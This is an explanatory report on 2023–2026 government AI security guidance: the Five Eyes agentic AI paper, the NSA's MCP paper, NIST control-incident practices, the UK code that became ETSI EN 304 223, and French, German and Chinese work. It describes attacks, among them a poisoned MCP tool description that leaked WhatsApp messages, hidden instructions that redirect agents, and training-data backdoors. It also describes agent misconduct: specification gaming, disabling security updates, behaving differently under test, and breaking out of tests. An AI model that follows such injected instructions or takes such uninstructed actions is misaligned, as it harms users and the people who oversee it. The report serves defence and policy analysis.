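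An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mail account or a payment system, so that it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May. It was the first Five Eyes guidance specifically about agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for anyone who designs, sells or runs agents in government, infrastructure or industry.

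The agencies sort the risks into five overlapping categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. As an illustration, suppose a hospital delegates its purchasing to an agent that reads the purchasing inbox, compares offers, places orders and pays invoices.

Privilege is what the agent has permission to do. To avoid delays, the hospital lets the agent read every mailbox and change any record in the payment system. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, such as one that converts invoices to plain text, and uses it to get the agent to replace a supplier's bank details. The hospital then pays the next invoice to the attacker. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, because somebody with few rights has tricked a program with many rights into acting for them.

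The agencies describe a similar scenario, in which a procurement agent's wide access lets an attacker alter contracts and approve payments. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done. The hospital's agent could then read the purchasing inbox but not the director's, and pay existing suppliers but not change their bank details.

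The hospital can also introduce weaknesses when it first sets up the system. If the system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can keep using a permission that the hospital withdrew hours earlier. If the purchasing agent shares part of the network with the payroll agent, an attacker who breaks into one can reach the other. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request and keeping firm boundaries between agents.

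Agents can do damage without any attacker. If the hospital tells its agent never to run out of surgical gloves, the agent might order a ten-year supply, which satisfies the instruction but overspends the budget. Researchers call this specification gaming. The agencies' example is an agent that disables security updates because restarting a server would reduce the server's uptime. Their behaviour risks also include agents that attackers manipulate, perhaps with instructions hidden in a supplier's email, and agents that act differently during a test. Their advice includes explicitly listing forbidden actions, trying agents out in a sealed-off environment, and running red-team exercises. They concede that filtering what the agent reads offers only partial protection.

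Structural risks come from connecting agents to each other. In a hospital's purchasing system, for example, one agent might forecast demand, another choose suppliers and a third pay. If the first produces a false figure and the others rely on it, the hospital could pay for a thousand unneeded ventilator filters before anyone notices. To contain such errors, the agencies recommend checking important outputs against several sources, limiting each agent's computing and tool calls, and isolating agents so that one failure doesn't spread.

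Afterwards the hospital has to work out what went wrong, which is hard because each agent saw only part of the task, the logs are very long, and the same prompt may lead to a different action when investigators rerun it. The agencies therefore recommend combined logs that the agents cannot edit, and a policy that sets out in advance who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

In the introduction, the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This rules out most of the hospital's original plan. The agent can sort the inbox and draft orders, but a member of staff has to approve the payments, and the hospital rather than the agent decides which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. An ordinary program that matches invoices to orders may be enough, and a message can't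 persuade it to do something else.

This limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring approval from both several agents and a person. They probably expect many readers to ignore the limit and want to reduce the danger when they do. Five weeks later Trump signed NSPM-11, which was meant to get the newest models to national security staff. The two positions don't contradict each other outright, because a model need not be an agent, but an official would find it hard to follow both.

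### The Model Context Protocol

The NSA's next paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), was narrower and more technical. The agency issued it alone on 20 May. It covers a widely used method of connecting models to tools, and is for organisations that use the protocol in important systems and developers who build the connections. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. According to Anthropic, as cited in TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have adopted it.

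When somebody asks a travel assistant to plan a trip, the model may request flight times. A program called a client turns the request into a standard message, and a server passes the message to the right tool and returns the answer. The protocol sets the format of the messages but leaves most of the security, including whether to check who is making a request, to whoever builds the parts.

The NSA describes how researchers exploited this freedom by connecting an assistant to two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. Each server supplies a written description of its tools, which the model reads as part of its input. The malicious server's description manipulated the assistant into handing over the user's WhatsApp messages. The server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so even a user who had carefully checked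 the tool before approving it would have lost the messages.

The agency's main advice is to treat every tool, and everything a tool returns, as untrusted. Organisations should check each request against a strict format, isolate tools from the rest of the operating system, and keep tools that handle public data away from private records. They should also sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker cannot record them and resend them later. The NSA also recommends scanning the network for MCP servers that staff have set up without permission, and names several programs that can do this.

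### Where the advice comes from

The MCP paper cites 25 sources, all of them public. Nine are articles or code from security and software companies, eight are documentation from the protocol's developers, and four are academic preprints. The other four are a news article, material from two industry security projects, and the Five Eyes guidance on agents.

The NSA also lists six security problems found in the protocol's practical use and backs each with public research. Its wording occasionally suggests that it has evidence beyond this research. For example, the agency writes that open-source agents "were observed" exposing sensitive data, without saying who observed them, but the source it cites is an article by the security company HiddenLayer.

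*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has no footnotes, but it ends with a reading list of public documents from the agencies themselves, NIST and the European standards body ETSI, along with two public catalogues of attacks on AI, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies do not report having detected any attack on an agent. They describe threat intelligence about agents as "still evolving" and ask organisations to work with AI developers and governments to compile more. Agencies with extensive secret evidence of such attacks might write the same thing to avoid revealing it, but the text gives no reason to assume that these agencies have such evidence.

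Intelligence may still have influenced the choice of subjects. If the NSA had learned that a foreign service was attacking MCP servers, it could have written this same paper and cited only public work. Outsiders can't rule this out. But secret knowledge sometimes leaves traces, as it did in DES, where outsiders could see that the tables had a structure long before they could explain it. Neither of the May 2026 documents contains advice that would puzzle someone who knew the public research.

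The agencies sometimes publish their own observations. In August 2026, the NSA and others warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens industrial controllers and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, ExecutiveGov reports. That gives defenders specific activity to search for, and the two May documents contain nothing comparable about attacks on AI systems. Readers with a defence access card may get more, since the NSA keeps part of its guidance behind a login that requires one.

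### Criticism and uptake

Much of this advice is generic. When the NSA issued guidance in 2026 on defending networks against attackers who use AI, its basic recommendations were to keep an inventory of the network, use multi-factor authentication and install security updates. Security specialists were recommending all of these long before language models existed. The guidance on agentic AI is also too long. It contains more than a hundred recommendations and does not rank them, so a firm with one security officer would not know where to start.

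The agencies answer the charge by arguing that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. In the agentic guidance, they urge organisations to handle AI within their existing security programmes and not as a separate discipline. If they are right, we should expect their advice to be familiar. Yet less than three weeks later, the NSA wrote in the MCP paper that agents introduce new risks that established defences "do not adequately address". Both positions can be partly true. Limiting an agent's permissions is old advice that would have saved the hospital's money, but no established method reliably stops a model from following instructions hidden in the text it reads.

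The guidance is also slow. The NSA's paper appeared eighteen months after Anthropic released MCP. It describes six practical problems, all of which outside researchers had published in 2025. One of them, a flaw in a tool for testing MCP servers, already had a fix. An organisation that waited for the NSA would have been exposed for months to publicly documented attacks.

In the agencies' defence, originality is a poor measure of this kind of document. A hospital security officer who wants to stop an agent from paying invoices has to persuade a finance director who likes the savings. An article by a small security company probably won't convince the director, but a warning from six agencies in five countries might. Agreement among governments also helps suppliers, because a company that sells agents in Sydney, Ottawa and London can work from one list. Some delay is unavoidable because negotiating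 a joint text takes time, but that doesn't excuse the delay in the MCP paper, which the NSA wrote alone.

The advice may also be plain because the agencies removed whatever would have exposed sources and methods. This may be true of particular recommendations, but it deserves little weight as a general defence, because it would excuse any document, however thin.

There is little evidence of how many organisations follow the advice, and nobody seems to have published a count of those that removed permissions from an AI agent because of it. Law firms have told their clients about the guidance, and Alston & Bird suggested responding to the data guidance by updating incident plans and auditing existing AI projects. Vendors use the guidance in their marketing. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, for example, presents Symantec and Carbon Black products as ways to apply the agencies' principles.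 In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review the agentic guidance, but it was promoting its own work.

### Incidents without an attacker

In October 2026 the NSA's advice moved from attacks on AI systems to harm caused by AI systems acting outside their instructions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 such incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and estimates that about half affected an outside party.

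On 16 October, NIST issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* jointly with the NSA and CISA. In the title, "super intelligence" means AI, following Trump's September order. CAISI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA produced the document, which is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The NSA (2026) said it was meant to help them plan for, recognise, contain and report incidents.

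The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. For example, it is a control incident if a hospital's agent breaks into a supplier's network during a test because it needs a price list. It is not a control incident if the agent sends out patient records because of hidden instructions in an email, since an outsider instructed it.

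The ten practices are voluntary and follow an incident from beginning to end:

- **Prepare:** set up technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and make sure the monitoring itself works.
- **Respond:** preserve the evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** confirm that containment works before the agents resume.
- **Report:** inform those affected, notify the government, and share lessons publicly where appropriate.

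The document immediately drew the same complaint about generic advice. A Russian technology site's article, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), found no fundamentally new methods in it, only existing practices in a common checklist. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST said the document drew on established incident-handling frameworks and CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. CAISI is a civilian body, and it is not clear what the NSA added.

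The NSA may learn more from this guidance than it contributed. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre, after meeting any legal duty to report. An account of how an agent escaped from a test could help the NSA warn other developers, but it could also describe a software flaw useful to the agency's own hackers.

Writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the document is for laboratories, although many of the victims were neither training nor testing agents. He also notes that its advice on monitoring leaves out identity, the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. He has a commercial interest in pointing out such gaps, but they matter. The Five Eyes guidance of May partly fills the second gap, since it covers identity at length for organisations that run agents. It offers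 much less to a company that runs none and finds somebody else's agent in its network.

The voluntary practices may still acquire some legal force. According to National Law Review, they are likely to become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation designed and used AI reasonably, and the new definitions are likely to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and that a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

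## British guidance that became a European standard

The NSA's advice on securing AI has not gone beyond advice, but much of the content of a British-led document from 2023 was in a European Standard two years later. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, led the work on the first version, but a civilian ministry and a standards body with mostly corporate members did much of the later work, largely in public.

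### The guidelines of November 2023

NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* on 27 November 2023, though CISA (2023) announced them in Washington on 26 November. Another 21 agencies and ministries signed, for a total of 23 from 18 countries. The signatories ranged from the NSA and South Korea's National Intelligence Service to Nigeria's information technology agency. Seventeen outside organisations also contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so even the first version drew on knowledge from outside the agencies.

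The guidelines are for anyone who provides an AI system, including companies that build on someone else's model. The agencies argue that users rarely see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the supplier of a component should take responsibility for the security of people further down the supply chain and warn them about any risk it cannot remove.

Most of the advice describes a well-run company in the second person, as in "You know where your assets reside". Advice in this form is hard to check. The developer of a chatbot, the hospital that installs it and the firm that supplied the training data could each decide that "you" meant one of the others.

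### The consultation and the Code of Practice

NCSC describes itself in its slides *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* as part of the government but "not a policy department or a regulator". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is a policy department, ran the next stage. From 15 May to 9 August 2024, it consulted on a draft code of twelve principles and a plan to turn the code into a global standard.

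It received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) gives the results:

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Does the draft name the right groups as responsible? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Is there enough detail to improve security? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
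| Should the code include anything else? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would it have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each principle. They liked the plan more than the draft, and DSIT overstated support for the draft by writing that "a majority" had found it detailed enough, when the figure was 45%. The respondents were also self-selected. Of the 72 organisations that gave a location, about five (7%) were in Europe outside the United Kingdom, which is few for a text on its way to becoming a European Standard.

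The most common complaint was that the draft lacked detail. DSIT hired Kainos, an IT company, to write an implementation guide, and DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. DSIT also changed the code itself in response to other objections. The draft code had given duties to "data controllers", a term already used in data protection law, so DSIT renamed them "data custodians". Respondents noticed that the draft did not cover what happens when a system is retired, so DSIT added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. Some thought the rules on red-teaming were too prescriptive, especially as no international framework for it existed. DSIT reduced them to a requirement to test systems before deployment and a recommendation to use independent testers.

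DSIT rejected proposals to cover ethics and bias, which it considered outside the scope of a security code. It also refused to make the requirements compulsory, citing support for its voluntary approach. Hardly any organisation supplied cost figures, although the form asked for them. DSIT had none either, and replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That reply doesn't account for how likely such an attack is, which a small firm might reasonably want to know before paying for security.

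DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Nearly every provision names who has to act: developers, system operators (the organisations that deploy a system), data custodians or some combination of these. The hospital in the earlier example could now tell which provisions apply to it.

### From code to European Standard

DSIT took the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a non-profit association in the south of France. Most of ETSI's members are companies, many of them from outside Europe. DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast.

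ETSI's committee on securing AI quickly turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A technical specification needs only the agreement of ETSI members, normally reached by consensus in the committee that drafts it. A European Standard, or EN, must also go through a public enquiry and a vote by the national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution. Larger countries' votes count for more, and companies have no vote of their own at that stage.

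The enquiry and the vote on EN 304 223 ran together from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's appeared a week later. The Slovenian standard, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), is ETSI's English text with a Slovenian cover. National bodies are obliged to adopt ENs, so its adoption is little evidence that anyone in Slovenia uses it.

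The wording hardly changed as the British Code became a European standard. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports 13 principles and 72 separate items in the April specification, the same numbers as in the Code and in the final standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). ETSI fixed a garbled sentence about disposing of models and added notes linking the roles to those in the EU's AI Act. ETSI's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", presumably by mistake.

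Another oddity, harder to excuse, is the definition of "affected entities", a group DSIT added after the consultation. It defined them as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect, when it probably meant those affected indirectly. The definition got through the committee, the public enquiry and the national vote without correction.

### "Shall" and "should"

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI bans "must" except in quotations. Neither word obliges anyone to use the standard, but an organisation that claims to conform has to meet every applicable "shall" and can fall short of a "should".

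Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain a "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only a "should", which marks a recommendation. System operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only recommended, so an operator who never opened them could still conform. Using independent security testers is also only recommended.

DSIT wrote in its response that it had upgraded a provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall" because of feedback, but the word is still "should" in both the published Code and the European Standard. Whatever the reason, an outsider can quickly find the discrepancy by comparing public documents.

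### One requirement from beginning to end

The 2023 guidelines include a paragraph headed "Document your data, models and prompts". It lists what good documentation contains, such as the sources of the training data, the system's limitations, and "cryptographic hashes or signatures".

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. For example, a hospital that downloads an X-ray-reading model from a file-sharing site can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the hash the developer published. If the hashes differ, the hospital doesn't have the developer's file.

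The draft code of May 2024 listed hashes and signatures in a "should" provision about documentation. Respondents objected that the purpose ought to be to release the hashes, so that other people could check what they had received. DSIT moved hashes to a separate provision and changed "should" to "shall": "Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. ETSI copied this provision word for word into the European Standard.

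So an item in a list had become a requirement that an assessor can check in minutes, and the improvement came from outside the government. But the revision also dropped the words "or signatures", and DSIT's response doesn't explain why. Signatures offer stronger protection than hashes. An intruder who takes over the developer's download page can replace both the model and the hash printed beside it, and the hospital's comparison will then succeed. To forge a signature, the intruder would also need the developer's secret key. Developers can still sign their models, but they don't have to do so to conform. Neither method helps if somebody poisoned the training data, because the developer would publish a correct hash or signature for the poisoned model.

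### Certification and the AI Act

A company can have its conformity with the standard assessed. ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate AI systems against the standard, and a private firm is free to issue a certificate afterwards. There does not seem to be an official certification scheme. A few respondents to the consultation asked for one, but DSIT promised only to continue its discussions with certifiers. The page that sells the Slovenian version advertises several certification companies, but these are sponsored listings and aren't evidence that anyone has accredited the companies for this standard.

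Some provisions would be much easier to assess than the one on hashes. ETSI requires developers and operators to have a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and an assessor can easily check whether one exists. Other provisions let companies decide how much to do. Operators must apply controls in line with "their corporate risk tolerance", so a firm with a high tolerance will need few of them. Developers and operators must also ensure that systems are built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current language model could meet that requirement if it were read literally, since nobody has a reliable defence against instructions hidden in a model's input. ETSI itself warns in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls are in place. In practice, an assessor can check only that a company tried to protect its systems against these attacks.

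Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist attempts to change their behaviour or output by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must also have measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. EN 304 223 addresses many of the same risks and applies to far more systems.

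However, meeting the ETSI standard is not a recognised way to comply with the Act. The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these standards, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of them, on quality management, and links it to the Act and the Commission's request. The Estonian entry for the ETSI standard, in EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no related directives or regulations. A company that sells recruitment software can cite its ETSI assessment as evidence of good practice, but a regulator may decide that it isn't enough.

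### What the open process could not supply

Organisations can use this standard without trusting GCHQ, because the drafters listed public sources at the head of most of the principles, including NIST, Google, the German federal security office and the OWASP and MITRE catalogues of attacks. The standard's British origin is also public. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the 2023 guidelines and the Code as the documents the standard builds on. This openness probably made it easier for other countries to vote for a text that began inside an intelligence agency.

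Voting alone offers limited protection. Dual EC also went through formal procedures, at ISO and at NIST, and became a standard with its trapdoor intact. EN 304 223 is safer mainly because it consists of ordinary sentences about access controls, logs and paperwork, so anyone who thinks a sentence is bad advice can say why.

Because the standard went through a public enquiry, it contains nothing that only an intelligence agency would know. The clearest example is the theft of model weights. The NSA was worried about this before the AISC existed, yet only one of the 72 provisions mentions weights, and it requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. What is proportionate depends on who is trying to steal them, since protections that stop a dishonest employee won't stop a foreign intelligence service with a year to work on the theft. The agencies have secret reports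 on which developers such services are targeting. They could brief those developers privately, but they couldn't put the reports through a public enquiry.

A standard can also become outdated. The text of EN 304 223 dates largely from 2024 and does not contain the word "agent". One provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, which would have stopped the hospital's purchasing agent from changing bank details. But the standard does not address agents that pass errors to each other, which the Five Eyes agencies covered in May 2026. Guidance can change as soon as its authors agree on new wording, whereas a new edition of the EN needs another enquiry and another vote.

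Some of what is missing is still unknown rather than secret, such as a reliable defence against prompt injection. The British government set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with an initial £8.22 million, partly to work on such problems. GCHQ, the NCSC and the defence ministry's research laboratory take part. The founding partners outside government included the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The government also invited companies to contribute.

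The arrangement gives GCHQ a way to put questions to academics without telling them everything that prompted the questions. If the academics publish, other researchers can test the answers, and ETSI can use them in a later edition. How much they have published is hard to establish, because academics publish under the names of their universities and often mention a funder only in the acknowledgements. (LASR Labs, a London research programme on AI safety, is a separate organisation with the same initials, which doesn't help anyone trying to count.)

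## How France, Germany and China divide the work

Britain's advice on AI security began inside GCHQ, but France and Germany keep network defence and foreign signals intelligence in separate organisations. Both countries' national cyber agencies publish a lot about AI, so their work is a fair test of whether useful advice needs an intelligence agency behind it. China is harder to judge because different bodies sign its standards and its public warnings, and the links between those bodies are mostly hidden.

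### Where ANSSI and the BSI sit

France set up its national cyber agency, ANSSI, in 2009. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), a coordinating office under the Prime Minister. The DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, handles foreign signals intelligence and answers to the armed forces ministry. In a 2018 review of cyber defence, the government defended this separation partly by arguing that companies more readily accept help from a state agency that doesn't also hack.

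Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service. Parliament made the BSI a civilian office under the interior ministry, and it opened in 1991 with a duty to advise business and the public as well as the government. The BND kept foreign signals intelligence and answers to the Chancellery.

Both agencies still work with the intelligence services. ANSSI meets the DGSE, the domestic intelligence service and the military cyber command in a centre that coordinates the response to serious attacks. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists the defence procurement agency as an institutional partner. The BSI belongs to the National Cyber Defence Centre alongside the BND, the domestic intelligence service and the police, and German law allows the BSI to give those services technical support.

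Outsiders cannot see what the agencies tell each other about AI. An ANSSI engineer may have read a DGSE report on a sabotaged model before writing a recommendation, but readers of the recommendation could not tell.

A separate defensive agency can still become involved in hacking. Germany's interior ministry supervises both the BSI and the federal criminal police, who are allowed to hack suspects' devices. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that the BSI had helped those police develop surveillance software while denying any involvement.

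### What they have published

ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* came out on 29 April 2024, two weeks after the NSA's first AI guidance. It is for organisations that use language models to summarise documents, answer questions or write code. ANSSI divides attacks on these systems into manipulation (misleading a running system with malicious queries), infection (tampering with the training data or inserting a back door) and exfiltration (stealing training data, users' data or the model's weights). It borrowed these categories from France's data protection regulator.

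ANSSI advises organisations to forbid pickle, a common file format for models, because a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer may carry out when it opens the file. Opening a downloaded model in this format could therefore install an attacker's program. ANSSI recommends safetensors instead, a format that keeps the model's numbers apart from any executable code.

ANSSI also explains why a trained model can't reliably limit each user to the training data they're allowed to see. A hospital can stop a porter from opening a patient's file, but if it trains a model on those files, it can't stop the model from repeating parts of them to the porter, because a neural network doesn't store each file separately. The agency therefore advises training a model only on data that its users may see. More sensitive documents can go in a separate database that checks the user's access rights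 before releasing anything to the model.

ANSSI told organisations to guard against side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing, and linked to research published only the month before. The researchers had shown that an eavesdropper could often guess an AI assistant's encrypted replies from the sizes of the data packets.

The BSI started earlier still. BSI (2024) dates the first version of its report on language models to 15 May 2023, four months before Nakasone announced the AISC. A revision in April 2024 added a table that matches each countermeasure to the risks it reduces. Much of the BSI's AI work takes place at a branch that opened in 2021 on the campus of Saarland University. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, Kühn (2025), who works for the BSI, puts the branch's staff at about 30 and lists close exchange with universities among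 its aims.

In November 2025 the BSI published a guide to evasion attacks, a category that includes prompt injection. The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made model such as GPT. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that the countermeasures include filters, carefully written prompts and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI's warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution".

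In the summary printed in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI says that it compiled the guide's findings from public sources and that the added value lies in the systematic approach. A competent agency can therefore write practical advice on one of the main attacks against language models without secret evidence. However, this method can only cover attacks that somebody has already published.

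### The risk analysis of February 2025

For the Paris AI summit, ANSSI led work on a broader document, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). Nineteen bodies from 18 other countries co-signed it, none of them American. At least four signatories are intelligence agencies or belong to one: the Dutch AIVD, South Korea's National Intelligence Service, and the British and Canadian cyber centres.

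They describe five ways in which things can go wrong:

- An intruder breaks into the computers that host the AI system.
- An attacker compromises a supplier.
- An attack spreads from the AI system to other systems connected to it, perhaps through hidden instructions.
- Staff rely too heavily on the system, or use public chatbots without telling the IT department.
- Somebody poisons the training data.

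The signatories' main advice is to base how much a system may do without human approval on how much harm a mistake would cause. They also recommend mapping suppliers and removing connections the task doesn't require.

They wrote that corrupting training data takes significant effort because developers were getting better at resisting it, a judgement that now looks too optimistic. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models) and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a simple back door that made them produce gibberish. An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, and gibberish is a mild result. But it took published experiments to correct the mistake, which the intelligence agencies among the signatories had not prevented.

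### Zero trust for language models

After a joint paper on AI programming assistants, ANSSI and the BSI published a more ambitious one in August 2025, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. It sets out six voluntary principles for people who design or run systems built on language models. The principles cover authentication and authorisation, limits on input and output, sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off space), monitoring, threat intelligence and staff awareness.

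Zero trust requires users and devices to prove repeatedly who they are and what they may do, even when a request comes from inside the network, which traditional networks would trust. For language models, ANSSI recommends limiting the system's access rights to what it needs.

Suppose a tax office uses an AI assistant to read letters, look up records and draft replies. A taxpayer sends a letter with hidden instructions to fetch a neighbour's record and quote it in the reply. On a traditional network, the records database might return the record simply because the request came from the assistant's server, which has permission to read everything.

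In a zero-trust design, each request could carry the clerk's identity and the case number. Ordinary software in front of the database, rather than the model, checks both every time and controls access. The hidden text can still trick the model into requesting the neighbour's file, but the software refuses the request because the clerk isn't working on that case.

This works only where software can recognise that a request is not allowed. If the letter tells the assistant to understate the sender's own income, the database will not block the change, because the record belongs to the case. A clerk has to catch the false figure, so the agencies want people to supervise critical decisions. According to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), they concede that "residual risks may remain" even in a system that follows every principle.

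The Five Eyes agencies recommended checking an agent's permissions on every request nine months later.

### ANSSI and the Five Eyes compared

ANSSI's 2024 recommendations and the Five Eyes' 2026 guidance on agents overlap on what an organisation should do before it lets a language model act on its other systems.

| | ANSSI, April 2024 | Five Eyes, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | Names safe and unsafe file formats; separates training, deployment and production; reserves graphics chips for the AI system | Gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials; limits its tool calls; isolates agents from one another |
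| Evidence cited | Footnotes to academic research and testing tools, plus a bibliography | No footnotes; a reading list of public documents |
| Threats named | Six points of attack on an example system | Five categories of risk, with hypothetical scenarios |

ANSSI is more precise about technical details and makes its evidence easier to trace. For example, a footnote to its warning about hidden instructions cites the research paper that demonstrated them.

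The Five Eyes agencies cover more of the risks of models that act on their own than ANSSI does. Their guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre hosts, includes agents that create other agents to handle part of a task. ANSSI was writing about chatbots with plugins and says little about agents passing errors to each other. Two years of technical change explain this difference better than access to intelligence does.

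ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, and the Five Eyes agencies nearly agree on how much AI systems should be allowed to do on their own. ANSSI says that an AI system must not carry out critical actions automatically, such as making bank transactions or creating privileged user accounts. This is firmer than the Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, because a hospital using an AI purchasing agent can see which actions the agent must not take automatically. Neither ANSSI's guidance nor the Five Eyes advice identifies a foreign service or hacking group behind any attack.

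### INESIA

France also needed somebody to test AI models. On 31 January 2025 it announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which is a partnership of existing bodies and has no legal status of its own. LNE (2025) names the four members:

- ANSSI
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms

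LNE has the longest testing record. It says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software and robots.

Indiplomacy reports that two offices steer the institute: the SGDSN, which also supervises ANSSI, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. France has put its cyber agency and its civilian testers in one partnership, whereas the United States divides testing between CAISI and the NSA. The DGSE is not a member of the French partnership. The SGDSN handles classified defence matters every day and could pass questions from the intelligence services to the testers, or results the other way, but whether it does so is not public.

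### China's standards and warnings

China's AI security standards come from TC260, the technical committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. It is part of the national standards system and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In February 2024 the committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

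The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and the committee uses it broadly. The 2024 document requires providers to sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. The list of harms begins with content that violates "core socialist values", so a model that repeats a forbidden political opinion fails a security requirement. The European standard EN 304 223 has nothing comparable.

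The public warnings come from the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The ministry joined the messaging platform WeChat in the summer of 2023, and its first post called on the whole of society to mobilise against espionage, according to The Star's *China’s spy agency takes to WeChat in espionage crackdown* (2023). In July 2025 it warned that criminals or hostile forces could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" for spreading disinformation and stealing data, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025).

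A month later the ministry turned to training data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that its list of contaminants included "biased viewpoints" alongside false information. Trivium China, a research firm, noted that the ministry returned to the subject in April 2026 with a warning about data poisoning. A Western engineer would use that term for deliberate tampering, but the ministry also counts biased opinions as contamination, which gives it a reason for censorship.

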